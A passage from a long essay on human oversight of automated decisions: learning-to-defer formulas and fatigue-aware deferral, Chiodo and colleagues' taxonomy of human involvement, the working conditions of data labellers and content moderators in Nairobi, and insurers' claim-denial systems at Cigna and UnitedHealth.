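At either price, the best combination beats both the model and the officers working alone. But this assumes that officers err on 5% of the applications they are sent. The bank measured that rate over all applications, while the rule sends officers only those that are hard for the model, which may be hard for people too. If officers err on 15% of the 300, they make 45 mistakes there, and the total is 59. Letting officers decide everything could then be better, with 50 mistakes, because their overall rate of 5% could consist of 45 mistakes on the hard applications and 5 on the easy ones. A bank that knew this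 would defer only the 100 hardest, which would leave 49 mistakes. The formula requires the person's chance of error on each kind of case, so a bank that puts in a single average will get the wrong rule.

Choosing c also means judging how bad a mistake is. If an officer costs the bank £30 an hour, a two-minute review costs £1. Setting c at 0.03 then values a mistake at about £33, which seems very low when the mistake is wrongly refusing a family a mortgage.

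### Tired reviewers and long queues

Most deferral methods assume that the person is equally reliable all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write that earlier methods "could just as well be applied to a black-box API" (a software service whose workings the user cannot see). They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases the radiologists cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

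Their own system learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session, tracks whether their recent answers were right, and defers to them less when their accuracy falls. In tests on simulated experts based on three real image annotators, overall accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignores time. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

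Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and want them used only for deferral. Their results suggest that an employer could often do without a live record. A system that received no feedback on the person's answers while in use lost at most 0.36 points, as long as the person's fatigue followed the pattern the system had learned. Feedback became more useful when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

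*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases a person has already handled. The simulated expert's performance improves at first, peaks and then declines with each further case. The system has a lower and an upper limit on how many cases it sends to the expert, and it outperformed earlier methods on four sets of images. However, the limits are meant to achieve a chosen level of automation, not to give the expert rest. The simulated expert never recovers during a session, so scheduling a break would not help in the simulation.

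Other work accounts for how many people are available. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) includes long-run limits that represent availability, workload or staffing. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers queries or passes them to a queue of experts. It adds a penalty for each waiting query, so the penalty for asking an expert depends on the backlog. When the queue is full, the user gets the model's answer. Suppose the bank used such a rule, and a backlog raised the penalty from 0.03 to 0.06. An applicant in the middle group would then get a human decision only when the bank was not busy.

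In this design the experts also act as the oracle in active learning. The software gets feedback on whether the language model was right only when an expert reviews the answer, so it defers more often at first to learn. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always correct, so they don't account for fatigue.

These methods are an improvement for the people in them, if only because a tired radiologist gets fewer cases. But they account for fatigue only when it leads to mistakes. Mou and colleagues' system treats a radiologist who stays accurate through great effort and goes home exhausted the same as one who finds the day easy.

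### What the formula leaves out

The formula represents the loan officer only by c and an error rate. A higher wage raises c, and her skill and fatigue change the error rate. If c consists only of the cost of her time, giving her ten minutes per file instead of two raises it fivefold to 0.15. The rule then sends her only the 100 hardest files, unless she also makes fewer mistakes. If she finds the work degrading, neither value changes until she makes more mistakes or asks for more money.

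She also cannot change the formula. In its simplest version, the loss treats a wrongful refusal as exactly as bad as a loan that is never repaid, even if she disagrees. She cannot lower the threshold to see more of the middle group, or change the question she is asked. If it is "accept or refuse?", she cannot answer that the applicant should come back in March, when the applicant's new job starts. The applicant has even less influence, since she cannot ask for her file to be among the 300.

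A computer scientist could fairly reply that the formula describes a task, not the standing of the person who does it. A hospital rota lists nurses as names and hours, and nobody assumes that the managers see them only that way. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), who also call the person an oracle in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, similarly say the term describes how a developer must design the system around answers nobody can predict, and implies nothing about how people behave. The same goes for some of the field's other language. When Wang, Guo and Chen (2022) write in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* of an approach that "exploits human's cognitive power", they probably just mean that the approach uses it.

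Deferral can also make the officer's job better. If the model handles the 700 easy files and the bank doesn't cut her hours, she has nearly seven minutes for each of the others instead of two. Those files also need her judgement, which partly answers Wiener's complaint about wasted abilities. There can also be good reasons not to let her choose her own cases. Madras and colleagues argue that a model should defer less often to a biased decision-maker on cases from the group that person treats unfairly, if the model is less biased.

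The reply is convincing as a defence of the mathematics, but less so as a defence of a bank that installs the rule and nothing else, because the software then determines what the officer does all day. A rota is acceptable partly because nurses can complain about it, swap shifts and take the matter to their union.

A human-in-command version could keep the same formula and add rules about who controls it. A committee that includes loan officers and someone who speaks for applicants would set c and decide how many unpaid loans are as bad as one wrongful refusal. The table above would help them, since it shows that doubling c spares the officers 200 files but causes ten more mistakes. The bank's written terms on who may suspend the model could also say what triggers a suspension, such as officers' errors on deferred files reaching 15%, and who decides applications in the meantime. Officers could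 take over a file that the model had kept, since Mou and colleagues also recommend that experts be able to override the system. Applicants could ask for a person. These changes would take the bank some time and money.

### How much a person's answer can change

Chiodo and colleagues ask how far a person's answers can affect the result once a system is running. They use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve. In that theory an oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. They treat the whole decision process as such a machine, with the person as the source. They call a question "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the machine does not count. This gives three types of design, which they illustrate with software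 that plans a car journey:

- **Trivial monitoring** involves no real questions. The software proposes one route, and the driver can take it or leave it. Mathematically the machine computes a "total function", one that does not depend on the person.
- **Endpoint action** involves one real question, at the end. The software offers several routes, perhaps the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a "many-one reduction".
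- **Involved interaction** involves more than one real question, and possibly no fixed limit. The driver says that she wants to visit her sibling, and the software asks when, what she needs to bring and who is coming, with each answer affecting what it asks next. It may end up suggesting the train. This corresponds to a "Turing reduction".

The classification separates jobs that the phrase "human in the loop" would lump together. A loan officer who can only approve or stop a refusal letter is doing trivial monitoring, even though every letter needs her approval. If she decides a deferred application herself, she is doing endpoint action. Nobody is in the loop for the 700 applications that the model decides itself.

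Chiodo and colleagues concede that a machine might ask many questions and then not use the answers, so an inspector of a real product would have to analyse the program as well as watch the screen. The mathematics also doesn't account for human limits. A route planner could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one choice at the end. The computation would be nearly the same, but the driver would have to choose from more than a million routes.

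For this reason they add five types of failure:

- The machine can fail, for example by producing biased results.
- The workflow can fail, for example by giving the person too little time or power.
- The interface can fail, for example by showing output that nobody can understand.
- The person can fail, for example through fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result despite evidence that it is wrong.
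- Outside circumstances can cause a failure, for example through unreasonable laws or workplace demands.

The list began with one author's ethics consultations for more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, and the team then checked it against published research. That author repeatedly heard developers blame problems on human error and conclude that they were not responsible. The list is useful mainly as a response to that reasoning. If the loan officer misses a mistake because she had only two minutes, a developer might call it human error, but on this list it is a workflow failure. The list does not show how common each type of failure is.

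Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. But they argue that more frequent turn-taking unavoidably makes it harder to establish whether the person or the machine caused a bad result. When the person gives only a single answer at the end, their contribution is easy to see, but the rest of the process stays hidden. On this view, designers have to choose between a system they can explain and one in which they can assign responsibility.

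The tension is real, but calling it unavoidable seems too strong. If the machine always gives the same output for the same answers, an investigator with a full log can rerun the process with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. Asking more questions does not guarantee a better explanation, since software can ask about an applicant's job, rent and savings without revealing how it weighs them. In the simpler designs, it is easy to establish who acted last, but that person may not bear most of the responsibility.

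## The people who label data and rate outputs

Papers on active learning take the "oracle" for granted, but a company has to find people to do the work. In 2006 the computer scientist Luis von Ahn gave a talk at Google on what he called "human computation", which meant running computations "in peoples' brains instead of silicon processors". *Human-aided artificial intelligence* (Mühlhoff, 2019) explains von Ahn's reasoning that almost anyone could recognise the objects in a photograph, while computers of the time mostly could not. People also had time to spare. By von Ahn's figures, they spent 9 billion hours playing solitaire in 2003.

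Von Ahn and Laura Dabbish had already built a game that used some of those hours. The ESP game, launched in 2003, paired two strangers online and showed them the same picture. Each typed words to describe it, and they scored when both entered the same word. Since they couldn't communicate or see each other's words, their best chance of agreeing was to name what was in the picture, so a match usually made a good label. In four months players produced more than 1.3 million labels for about 290,000 pictures. Google's image search covered about 425 million pictures at the time, and von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that unpaid players could label them all in six months. Google later acquired the game.

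This seems largely unobjectionable. Many players knew what the labels were for, and they could stop whenever they got bored. Von Ahn wanted to turn an "extremely tedious task into a game that's fun", and he seems to have succeeded. Other ways of getting people to supply data are harder to defend.

### Capturing human judgement

People usually attribute the rise of deep learning, machine learning that uses large artificial neural networks, to better algorithms and faster chips. Mühlhoff adds a third cause, the supply of examples to learn from. By 2017 a company could download the algorithms free and rent the chips, but it still needed examples. Andrew Ng, who had led AI departments at Google and Baidu, said that year that the best face-recognition systems learned from more than 200 million images, and that he often launched products to collect data rather than revenue. Mühlhoff concludes that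 deep learning captures human intelligence rather than simulating it. Companies design websites and apps so that people supply judgements, often while doing something else, and the resulting "intelligence" belongs to the whole network of people and machines.

He distinguishes five forms of capture by what induces people to take part:

- Play, as in the ESP game.
- "Trapping and tracking", in which people do a task on the way to something else they want. reCAPTCHA, also von Ahn's, makes visitors to a website prove that they are human by recognising text or images, and reuses their answers as training data. Google Search records which result a person clicks and whether they come back to try another.
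- Social motives. People who tagged friends in Facebook photographs were also labelling faces. From 2017 Facebook notified users when its software recognised them in a picture and let them reply that it had the wrong person. The company presented this as a privacy feature, but it also checked the software's guesses.
- Nudges and discounts. Some insurers charge less if a customer wears an activity tracker or fits a tracking device in the car. Each customer's data helps the software sort other customers into risk groups.
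- Paid "clickwork". On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, workers do tasks that take a few seconds for a few cents. A programmer can send a task to a worker with a line of code, much as if the worker were another piece of software.

An ESP player loses nothing by stopping, whereas a clickworker may need the money for food. Mühlhoff recognises this difference and writes that a clickwork platform "converts economic power differentials into computing power".

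Mühlhoff's thesis is persuasive about where the ability comes from, but less so about what the finished model does. A model trained on the players' labels can label a new photograph when no player is online, which is what most people would mean by simulating the skill. The same system can therefore both capture and simulate a skill. Mühlhoff also took Ng's remark that progress slows near human-level accuracy as a sign that the potential of deep learning is tied to human skills. This argument is now dated. Sarkar (2023) points out in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”* that a program can learn a game by playing against itself, with no labelled examples. Developers have since applied automatic scoring to mathematics and programming too.

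The rest of the argument has held up better. *The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) extends it to chatbots. GPT-3, the language model at the core of the first ChatGPT, learned from about 500 billion words of books, forums and websites, and nobody asked the writers for consent. These writers don't fit neatly into any of the five groups, because most of them were writing for readers.

### Labelling toxic text in Nairobi

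ChatGPT also depended on paid labellers. GPT-3 had picked up a good deal of violent, racist and sexist language, so OpenAI built a second model to detect it. Workers labelled the abuse in passages of text, and the second model learned from those labels. OpenAI could then use it to check the chatbot's answers before users saw them, and to remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, traced the labels to Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi. From November 2021 OpenAI sent it tens of thousands of passages, some of them describing murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children in graphic detail. About three dozen workers formed three teams, which dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of them and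 read payslips and internal documents. The companies disputed several of the findings:

| | Workers and documents | The companies' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Sama: individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |
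| Responsibility | Workers blamed pressure to be productive for the lack of counselling | OpenAI: it set no targets, and Sama managed pay and mental health |

A labeller who handles 250 passages a shift has just over two minutes for each, about as long as the loan officer has for a file. At Sama's figure, she has nearly eight minutes. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which most people need about four minutes to read, so a labeller working to the higher target would have had to skim the longer ones.

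OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, may be a fairer comparison. The most junior labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, although the minimum wage figure may be before tax.

All four workers who agreed to speak to a journalist described lasting mental harm, and one called the work "torture". Because they were so few and had chosen to speak, their accounts cannot show how common such harm was among the three dozen workers. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. Those terms are sensible, but OpenAI had left the workers' care to Sama.

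The job took a good deal of judgement. In March 2022 a labeller was reading a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous partway through, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document that recorded her question. A labelling scheme needs people who notice cases like this, on which careful readers differ, but the labeller had to leave the decision to someone else.

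The workers had no more control over how the job ended. In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted or opened such images. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Managers instead told employees that the cancellation was because of TIME's recent exposé of Sama's work for Facebook.

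When Sama told the labellers that it didn't want to expose them to such content again, they replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to other work and lost the monthly bonus of about $70 that they had received on top of a basic salary of $170. Others lost their jobs. Sama may well have been right to stop, but it decided what was good for its workers without consulting them.

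### Moderators and the courts

Content moderators do a related job, deciding whether a user's post may stay up. On most platforms, posts appear without being checked first, and moderators mainly see those that other users report. Mühlhoff cites the researcher Sarah Roberts, who found that this selection exposes moderators to a high concentration of abuse, war and cruelty. He also foresaw platforms using a form of learning to defer, whose formula does not include a video's effect on the moderator who has to watch it.

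Coda Story's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) describes the work through several moderators. One, whom it calls Wabe, had taught science at a university in Ethiopia. At Sama he had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each Facebook post, for less than two dollars an hour. In January 2022 he opened a video of a massacre in Ethiopia's civil war and recognised friends among the victims. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused. He felt unable to leave the job because he had been imprisoned and tortured in his home country.

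Employers' support can also fail for reasons a list of benefits doesn't show. Majorel, another outsourcing company, told Coda Story that it offered psychological support around the clock and that staff praised it. A moderator who reviewed TikTok videos there said she had stopped going to individual therapy after her manager raised something she had told the therapist in confidence.

These workers often believed in the job, though that doesn't make it right to refuse them five minutes. Wabe said that "everybody is safe because of us", and a former Majorel moderator compared himself to a first responder. The stakes for people outside the company can be very high. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a case over the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, after Facebook posts had called him a threat to his neighbours. His son is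 one of the petitioners and, according to Coda Story, had tried in vain to have the posts removed.

The moderators' own cases have moved slowly. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging human trafficking and poor mental health support. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Former employee sues Meta & its contractor Sama for alleged human trafficking*, he says the job adverts gave no warning of the beheadings and child abuse he would see. If so, his agreement to take the job counts for little. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate".

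A larger case followed in 2023, when Sama gave up content moderation and Majorel took over the contract. More than 180 moderators sued for $1.6 billion, alleging low pay, poor conditions, unfair dismissal and blacklisting by Majorel. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta replied that a Kenyan court had no power over a company based abroad and that it had never employed the moderators. In April 2023 a judge ruled that the court could hear the dispute. Settlement talks collapsed that October. Meta lost an appeal in September 2024 and 185 moderators could take their case to trial, according to an announcement by the campaign group Foxglove that the Centre lists.

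The moderators' early victories did not get them paid. A speaker on Tech Policy Press said the companies had disobeyed a court order to keep paying salaries during the case. A former moderator, writing for the same outlet, described colleagues scattered across the continent and still waiting for their pay. Both accounts come from the moderators' side.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. Ngugi, in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (17 November 2026), wrote that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The central question, which Meta had raised at the start, was whether a company owes anything to people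 it never formally employed. A ruling in Meta's favour would let a company write the rules that moderators apply while leaving a contractor responsible for any harm. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has in effect sided with Meta, so the moderators can expect little help from politicians.

Meanwhile Sama had turned to labelling images and video. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that in February 2026 some Sama workers spoke to two Swedish newspapers about labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, including scenes of people undressing, having sex and handling bank details. Less than two months after the newspapers published their investigation, Meta ended the contract, saying that Sama did not meet its standards. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees notice of redundancy. Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* reports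 that Sama had tried to save the jobs and described such changes in clients' programmes as common in the industry. HapaKenya (2026) suspects a link with the mounting legal and regulatory pressure. The timing does not prove a link, but the redundancies give other labellers a reason to hesitate before speaking to journalists.

### Beyond the worst cases

Reporters tend to find people with a story to tell, and lawsuits are brought by people with a grievance. Much labelling, such as drawing boxes around cars in photographs, is harmless. Research on labellers' ordinary working lives finds less dramatic problems. Sarkar summarises work by Ding Wang and colleagues, presented in 2022, on the aspirations of data annotators in India. Employers there often required a degree and recruited computer science graduates by promising a career in AI, but the only promotions were into the labelling company's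 management. Annotators who tried to move into engineering or data science were told they lacked the right skills and experience.

Workers have also studied the industry themselves. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io mapped its supply chain. One of their maps, described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, shows data and knowledge flowing from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and from there to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. The map helps explain why a labeller may not know whom to complain to.

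Some accounts of the work are more favourable. Grace Mutung'u, a digital rights researcher in Nairobi, told Coda Story about young people from an informal settlement whom Sama had just hired. Many had finished secondary school, unlike their parents, and they called the job a dream come true because their education finally mattered. She said the mental health problems came later. Sarkar quotes an interview with the founder of Infolks, an Indian labelling company with a starting wage of about $200 a month. The founder said that his workers "are getting paid" and "are satisfied", so there was no need to think about who gets the credit.

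Mutung'u's account and the reply of the OpenAI labellers deserve more weight than an employer's word on whether his workers are satisfied. For many people this is the best job available, and closing it down would hurt them, but that does not necessarily mean they accept its terms. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators in Nairobi, some of them still in the job, voted to form a union, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to leave the work.

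### Does expertise change a labeller's standing?

AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write model answers and grade their systems' outputs, and pay them many times the Nairobi rates. These experts are also freer to refuse work, because they are harder to replace and most have another profession to go back to.

Developers may not listen to the people who label their data. Sarkar describes interviews with AI developers about the field workers who supplied their data, among them radiologists, oncologists, farmers, wildlife patrollers and teachers. The developers called these workers "corrupt", "lazy" and "non-compliant" rather than treating them as partners with knowledge to share, and tried to get better data through surveillance, games, incentives and penalties. This left the workers less room to express the finer judgements that made them worth consulting. Some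 were also labelling data for systems meant to automate part of their own jobs.

Those field workers were not highly paid graders, and a company has more reason to listen to a lawyer it pays $100 an hour. But the labellers in Nairobi and India were often well educated too. Wabe had been a university teacher, and one of his colleagues was a postgraduate psychology student. Their education did little for their standing because their employers could easily replace them. Having a scarce skill seems to help, but it may stay scarce only until the model has learned it.

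One could test an expert's standing by seeing what happens when she thinks the grading instructions are wrong. Suppose a lawyer must mark a chatbot's answer as "helpful" if it is confident and complete, but she believes a good answer would tell the user to see a solicitor. If the developers pay her for the hour she spends arguing and sometimes change the instructions, they are using her judgement. Otherwise she is in the same position as the labeller who asked about the ambiguous story, but is paid more.

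### Ghosts, heteromation and "collaboration"

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call the hidden human labour behind apparently automatic services "ghost work". Sarkar suggests two reasons why companies hide it: customers are more impressed by a machine that seems to work by magic, and investors prefer a product that can apparently grow without more staff. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's broader term, "heteromation", describes systems that leave essential tasks to people, who do them for little or no pay while others take most of the profit. Both terms fit Sama's labellers, but only "heteromation" fits the ESP players, because they did not work for a wage.

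Making workers visible, the remedy that "ghost work" suggests, can backfire. TIME's exposé drew worldwide attention to Sama's moderators, but managers said it also cost the OpenAI labellers their bonuses. Publicity helps workers more if they also have a contract or a union to protect them after the story is published.

Sarkar objects to the phrase "human-AI collaboration", which by December 2022 appeared in more than 2,250 papers on Google Scholar. To collaborate is to labour together, and he asks whose labour the machine contributes. When a designer uses ordinary software, he argues, the programmer gets credit for the tool and the designer for the design. AI involves a third party, the labeller, and calling the software a collaborator gives it credit for the labeller's work. He would rather call AI a tool.

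Sarkar is right about the credit owed to labellers, but calling the system a "tool" may not restore it. By his own account, the usual idea of a tool involves only a maker and a user, so it leaves out the labeller too. Anderson and Fort illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Bruno Latour. A hammer looks like a finished object, and people who pick one up don't usually think of those who mined and smelted the iron. Sarkar accepts that new words won't solve the problem, and that people adopted "collaboration" with good intentions, as an alternative to the idea that machines would replace everyone. Naming the labellers and stating their pay in a product's documentation would probably do more to credit them than either metaphor.

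### Scoring how much people take part

Anderson and Fort's alternative to "in the loop" and its relatives is a scale of participation with three dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Replaceable by anybody | Experienced in several activities | Unique: developers build the technology around this person's skills and life |
| Guidance | Tester: the system merely registers what they do | Trainer: developers act on their suggestions | Designer: they help design complex parts |
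| Persistence | Brief: they contribute to one phase | Sustained: they contribute until the project is complete | Evolving: their contribution carries over into other projects |

A group's rating is its three scores written in that order. In their example of a crowdsourced project, Anderson and Fort rate microworkers between 111 and 113, users at 122 and developers at 333. They give 112 or 113 to people who sit in self-driving cars with a red button to stop the car. The scale shows clearly that such a person has almost no influence on how the system works, even though they are formally in command because they can shut it down.

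It also helps with expert graders. A specialist doctor might score 3 for inclusion if the developers build a product around her knowledge, but 1 for guidance if they only record her grades. A rating of 313 would show that she was recognized for her skill but had no influence.

Persistence is the weak point. A microworker gets a 3 if later projects reuse the dataset, even if she worked for one afternoon and never heard of those projects. Sama's labellers would probably rate 113, because their labels went into a filter that OpenAI could also use to clean training data for later models. Most of them had lost the work within months, but the data persisted, so their score would rise as the company got more out of their work without paying or consulting them further.

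The ratings also depend on who does the scoring. Inclusion is partly a matter of how developers regard people, which an outsider can hardly check. Even the worked examples vary. Anderson and Fort discuss the self-driving car project twice, rating its end users 122 the first time and its car owners 121 the second. This would not trouble them much, since they care more about the reflection that leads to a rating than about the exact numbers. That is reasonable for a workshop discussion, but a regulator comparing two companies would need more reliable ratings.

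More seriously, the scale rests on the assumption that taking part is good for people. Some clickworkers may want an hour's paid work and no meetings, so a low rating need not mean they are worse off. The scale also leaves out pay, injury and the freedom to leave. Someone who labelled holiday photographs in the ESP game for fun would rate 113, the same as someone in Nairobi who was paid $1.32 an hour to read about child abuse. Anderson and Fort allow for further categories, and these three would be good ones to add.

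## Health insurance: algorithms and the staff who sign off their results

American health insurers employ thousands of doctors and nurses to judge whether care is "medically necessary", because an insurer may refuse to pay for care that is not. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the law puts a person in the loop. At Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, reporters found staff in this role who had little chance to use their judgement. Yet doctors and nurses ought to be in a stronger position than data labellers to disagree with a machine, since they are harder to replace and their licences give their opinions legal weight.

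### Denials signed in batches

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica, which investigated it with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that Cigna had built it more than a decade earlier. Staff drew up a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim was for a test or treatment not listed for the patient's illness, the software marked the claim for denial and passed it to a company doctor to sign. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

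Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. At two minutes per claim, the time the loan officer has for a file, they would have needed 10,000 hours. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

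Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so a denial leaves the patient with a bill but does not stop the care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

PxDx is not machine learning, because people wrote the list and the software only compares claims with it. But the doctor's job would be the same if a trained model picked the claims. She is in the loop either way under Baum and Laux's causal test, because Cigna needs her signature.

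The cost of review helps explain why nobody opened the files. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims used to be cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews would probably have cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors did not read the files. Cigna added the test despite a warning in the presentation of a "negative customer experience".

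The executives who approved this were humans in command. They knew what the system did, weighed its effects and could have withdrawn it. The doctors who signed and the patients who paid seem to have had no part in the decision.

### From forecast to discharge date

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is its private version. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the company's forecasting system, nH Predict, for people in Medicare Advantage. A patient who has had a stroke or broken a leg may need weeks of nursing and therapy after leaving hospital. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, while a private plan can stop paying once it decides the patient no longer needs to be there.

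Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated nH Predict for the health news site STAT in 2023, in a series that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. The software compares details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. From the records of similar patients, it estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will last and on what date it should end. naviHealth has published no study of how accurate these forecasts are.

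The forecast goes to a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, who follows the patient's progress. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the coordinator can approve more days, but only a medical director, who is a doctor, can deny them. On paper, this arrangement favours the patient. If the coordinator can't establish that the stay is still necessary, she refers the case to a medical director. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

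Former employees, however, told Ross and Herman that the predicted date became a target after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. The company told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly that date. When coordinators tried to extend a stay, managers asked why, and questioned whether those who tried repeatedly needed retraining.

A doctor could still overrule a coordinator who persisted. In 2021 staff in at least two states complained that doctors were cutting off coverage for patients whom staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth later told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read every document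 in a case.

The pressure on employees apparently became more exact. *Denied by AI*, the STAT journalists' entry for their series in the Online Journalism Awards, states that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days predicted, and that employees had to follow the forecasts almost exactly or "face termination". In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry, attributes the target to internal documents and dates it to 2023.

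For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target applied overall, so short stays could in principle balance a long one, but the margin was very small. Ross and Herman mention a patient whose forecast was 13.2 days and whose prescription for drip medicine ran 16 days beyond that. If a manager applied the 1% target to a group of patients with the same forecast, this one patient would use up the allowance for about 120 of them.

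Such a target also misuses an average, because even if a forecast is right on average, many patients will need longer than it predicts, and they will tend to be the sickest. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told the reporters that "the people who are the neediest are going to suffer". The target could also make the software look more accurate than it is. If patients go home on the predicted date because the insurer has stopped paying, their stays will match the forecast whether or not they have recovered.

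### What disagreement costs

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything, and patients are suing the company over it. The three accounts differ as follows:

| | Reporting by Ross and Herman | Allegations in the lawsuit | UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forecast does | Starts the process, sets the deadline for a decision and can influence it | Takes the place of doctors' decisions | Helps staff and families plan, and helps coordinators set review dates |
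| Who denies care | Doctors, some of whom deferred to the forecast | The company, by means of the software | Only doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on the forecast |
| What happens to staff who depart from it | Questions from managers, retraining and the threat of dismissal | Discipline | In court, it called records of pay and discipline irrelevant |

The Hospitalist's summary of the complaint includes the allegation about discipline. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) also accuses UnitedHealth of using AI to make "meritless coverage determinations".

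One of Ross and Herman's documents seems to conflict with the claim that doctors do not rely on the forecast. The forecast for Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer issued its denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer qualified for cover. However, this was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer. The document shows that one naviHealth doctor used the forecast in this way, but not how often others did.

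If the former employees are right, naviHealth could discourage disagreement without forbidding it. A coordinator had to explain her decision only if she departed from the forecast. To seek more days for a patient, she had to document the case, answer her manager's questions and perhaps risk her job, and a doctor who had not read her notes could still overrule her. The timing of the reviews added to the pressure, because the question of discharge came up on the day the software had predicted. Even without such pressure, automation bias might have led some staff to accept a wrong date.

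ProPublica did not report that Cigna punished its doctors for disagreeing with the software, but without the patient's file they had little basis for doing so. Giving them more authority to override the software would not have helped much unless they also had the records and the time to read them.

Several of naviHealth's former staff defended the software but objected to how managers applied it. They found it helpful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs, and one supported it because it was meant to get people home sooner, where most want to be and where infections are less likely. This fits Doctorow's view that people's opinion of a tool depends on who controls its use, though the evidence is only a handful of interviews.

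### Patients and appeals

Coordinators risked trouble at work, while patients could lose care or their savings. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict forecast a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying soon after that, when staff were still moving her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals and stayed for nearly three months, at a cost of almost $40,000, before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

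Patients who win an appeal may soon face another denial. Gloria Bent won two appeals against naviHealth's attempts to end her husband's cover after brain surgery. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal.

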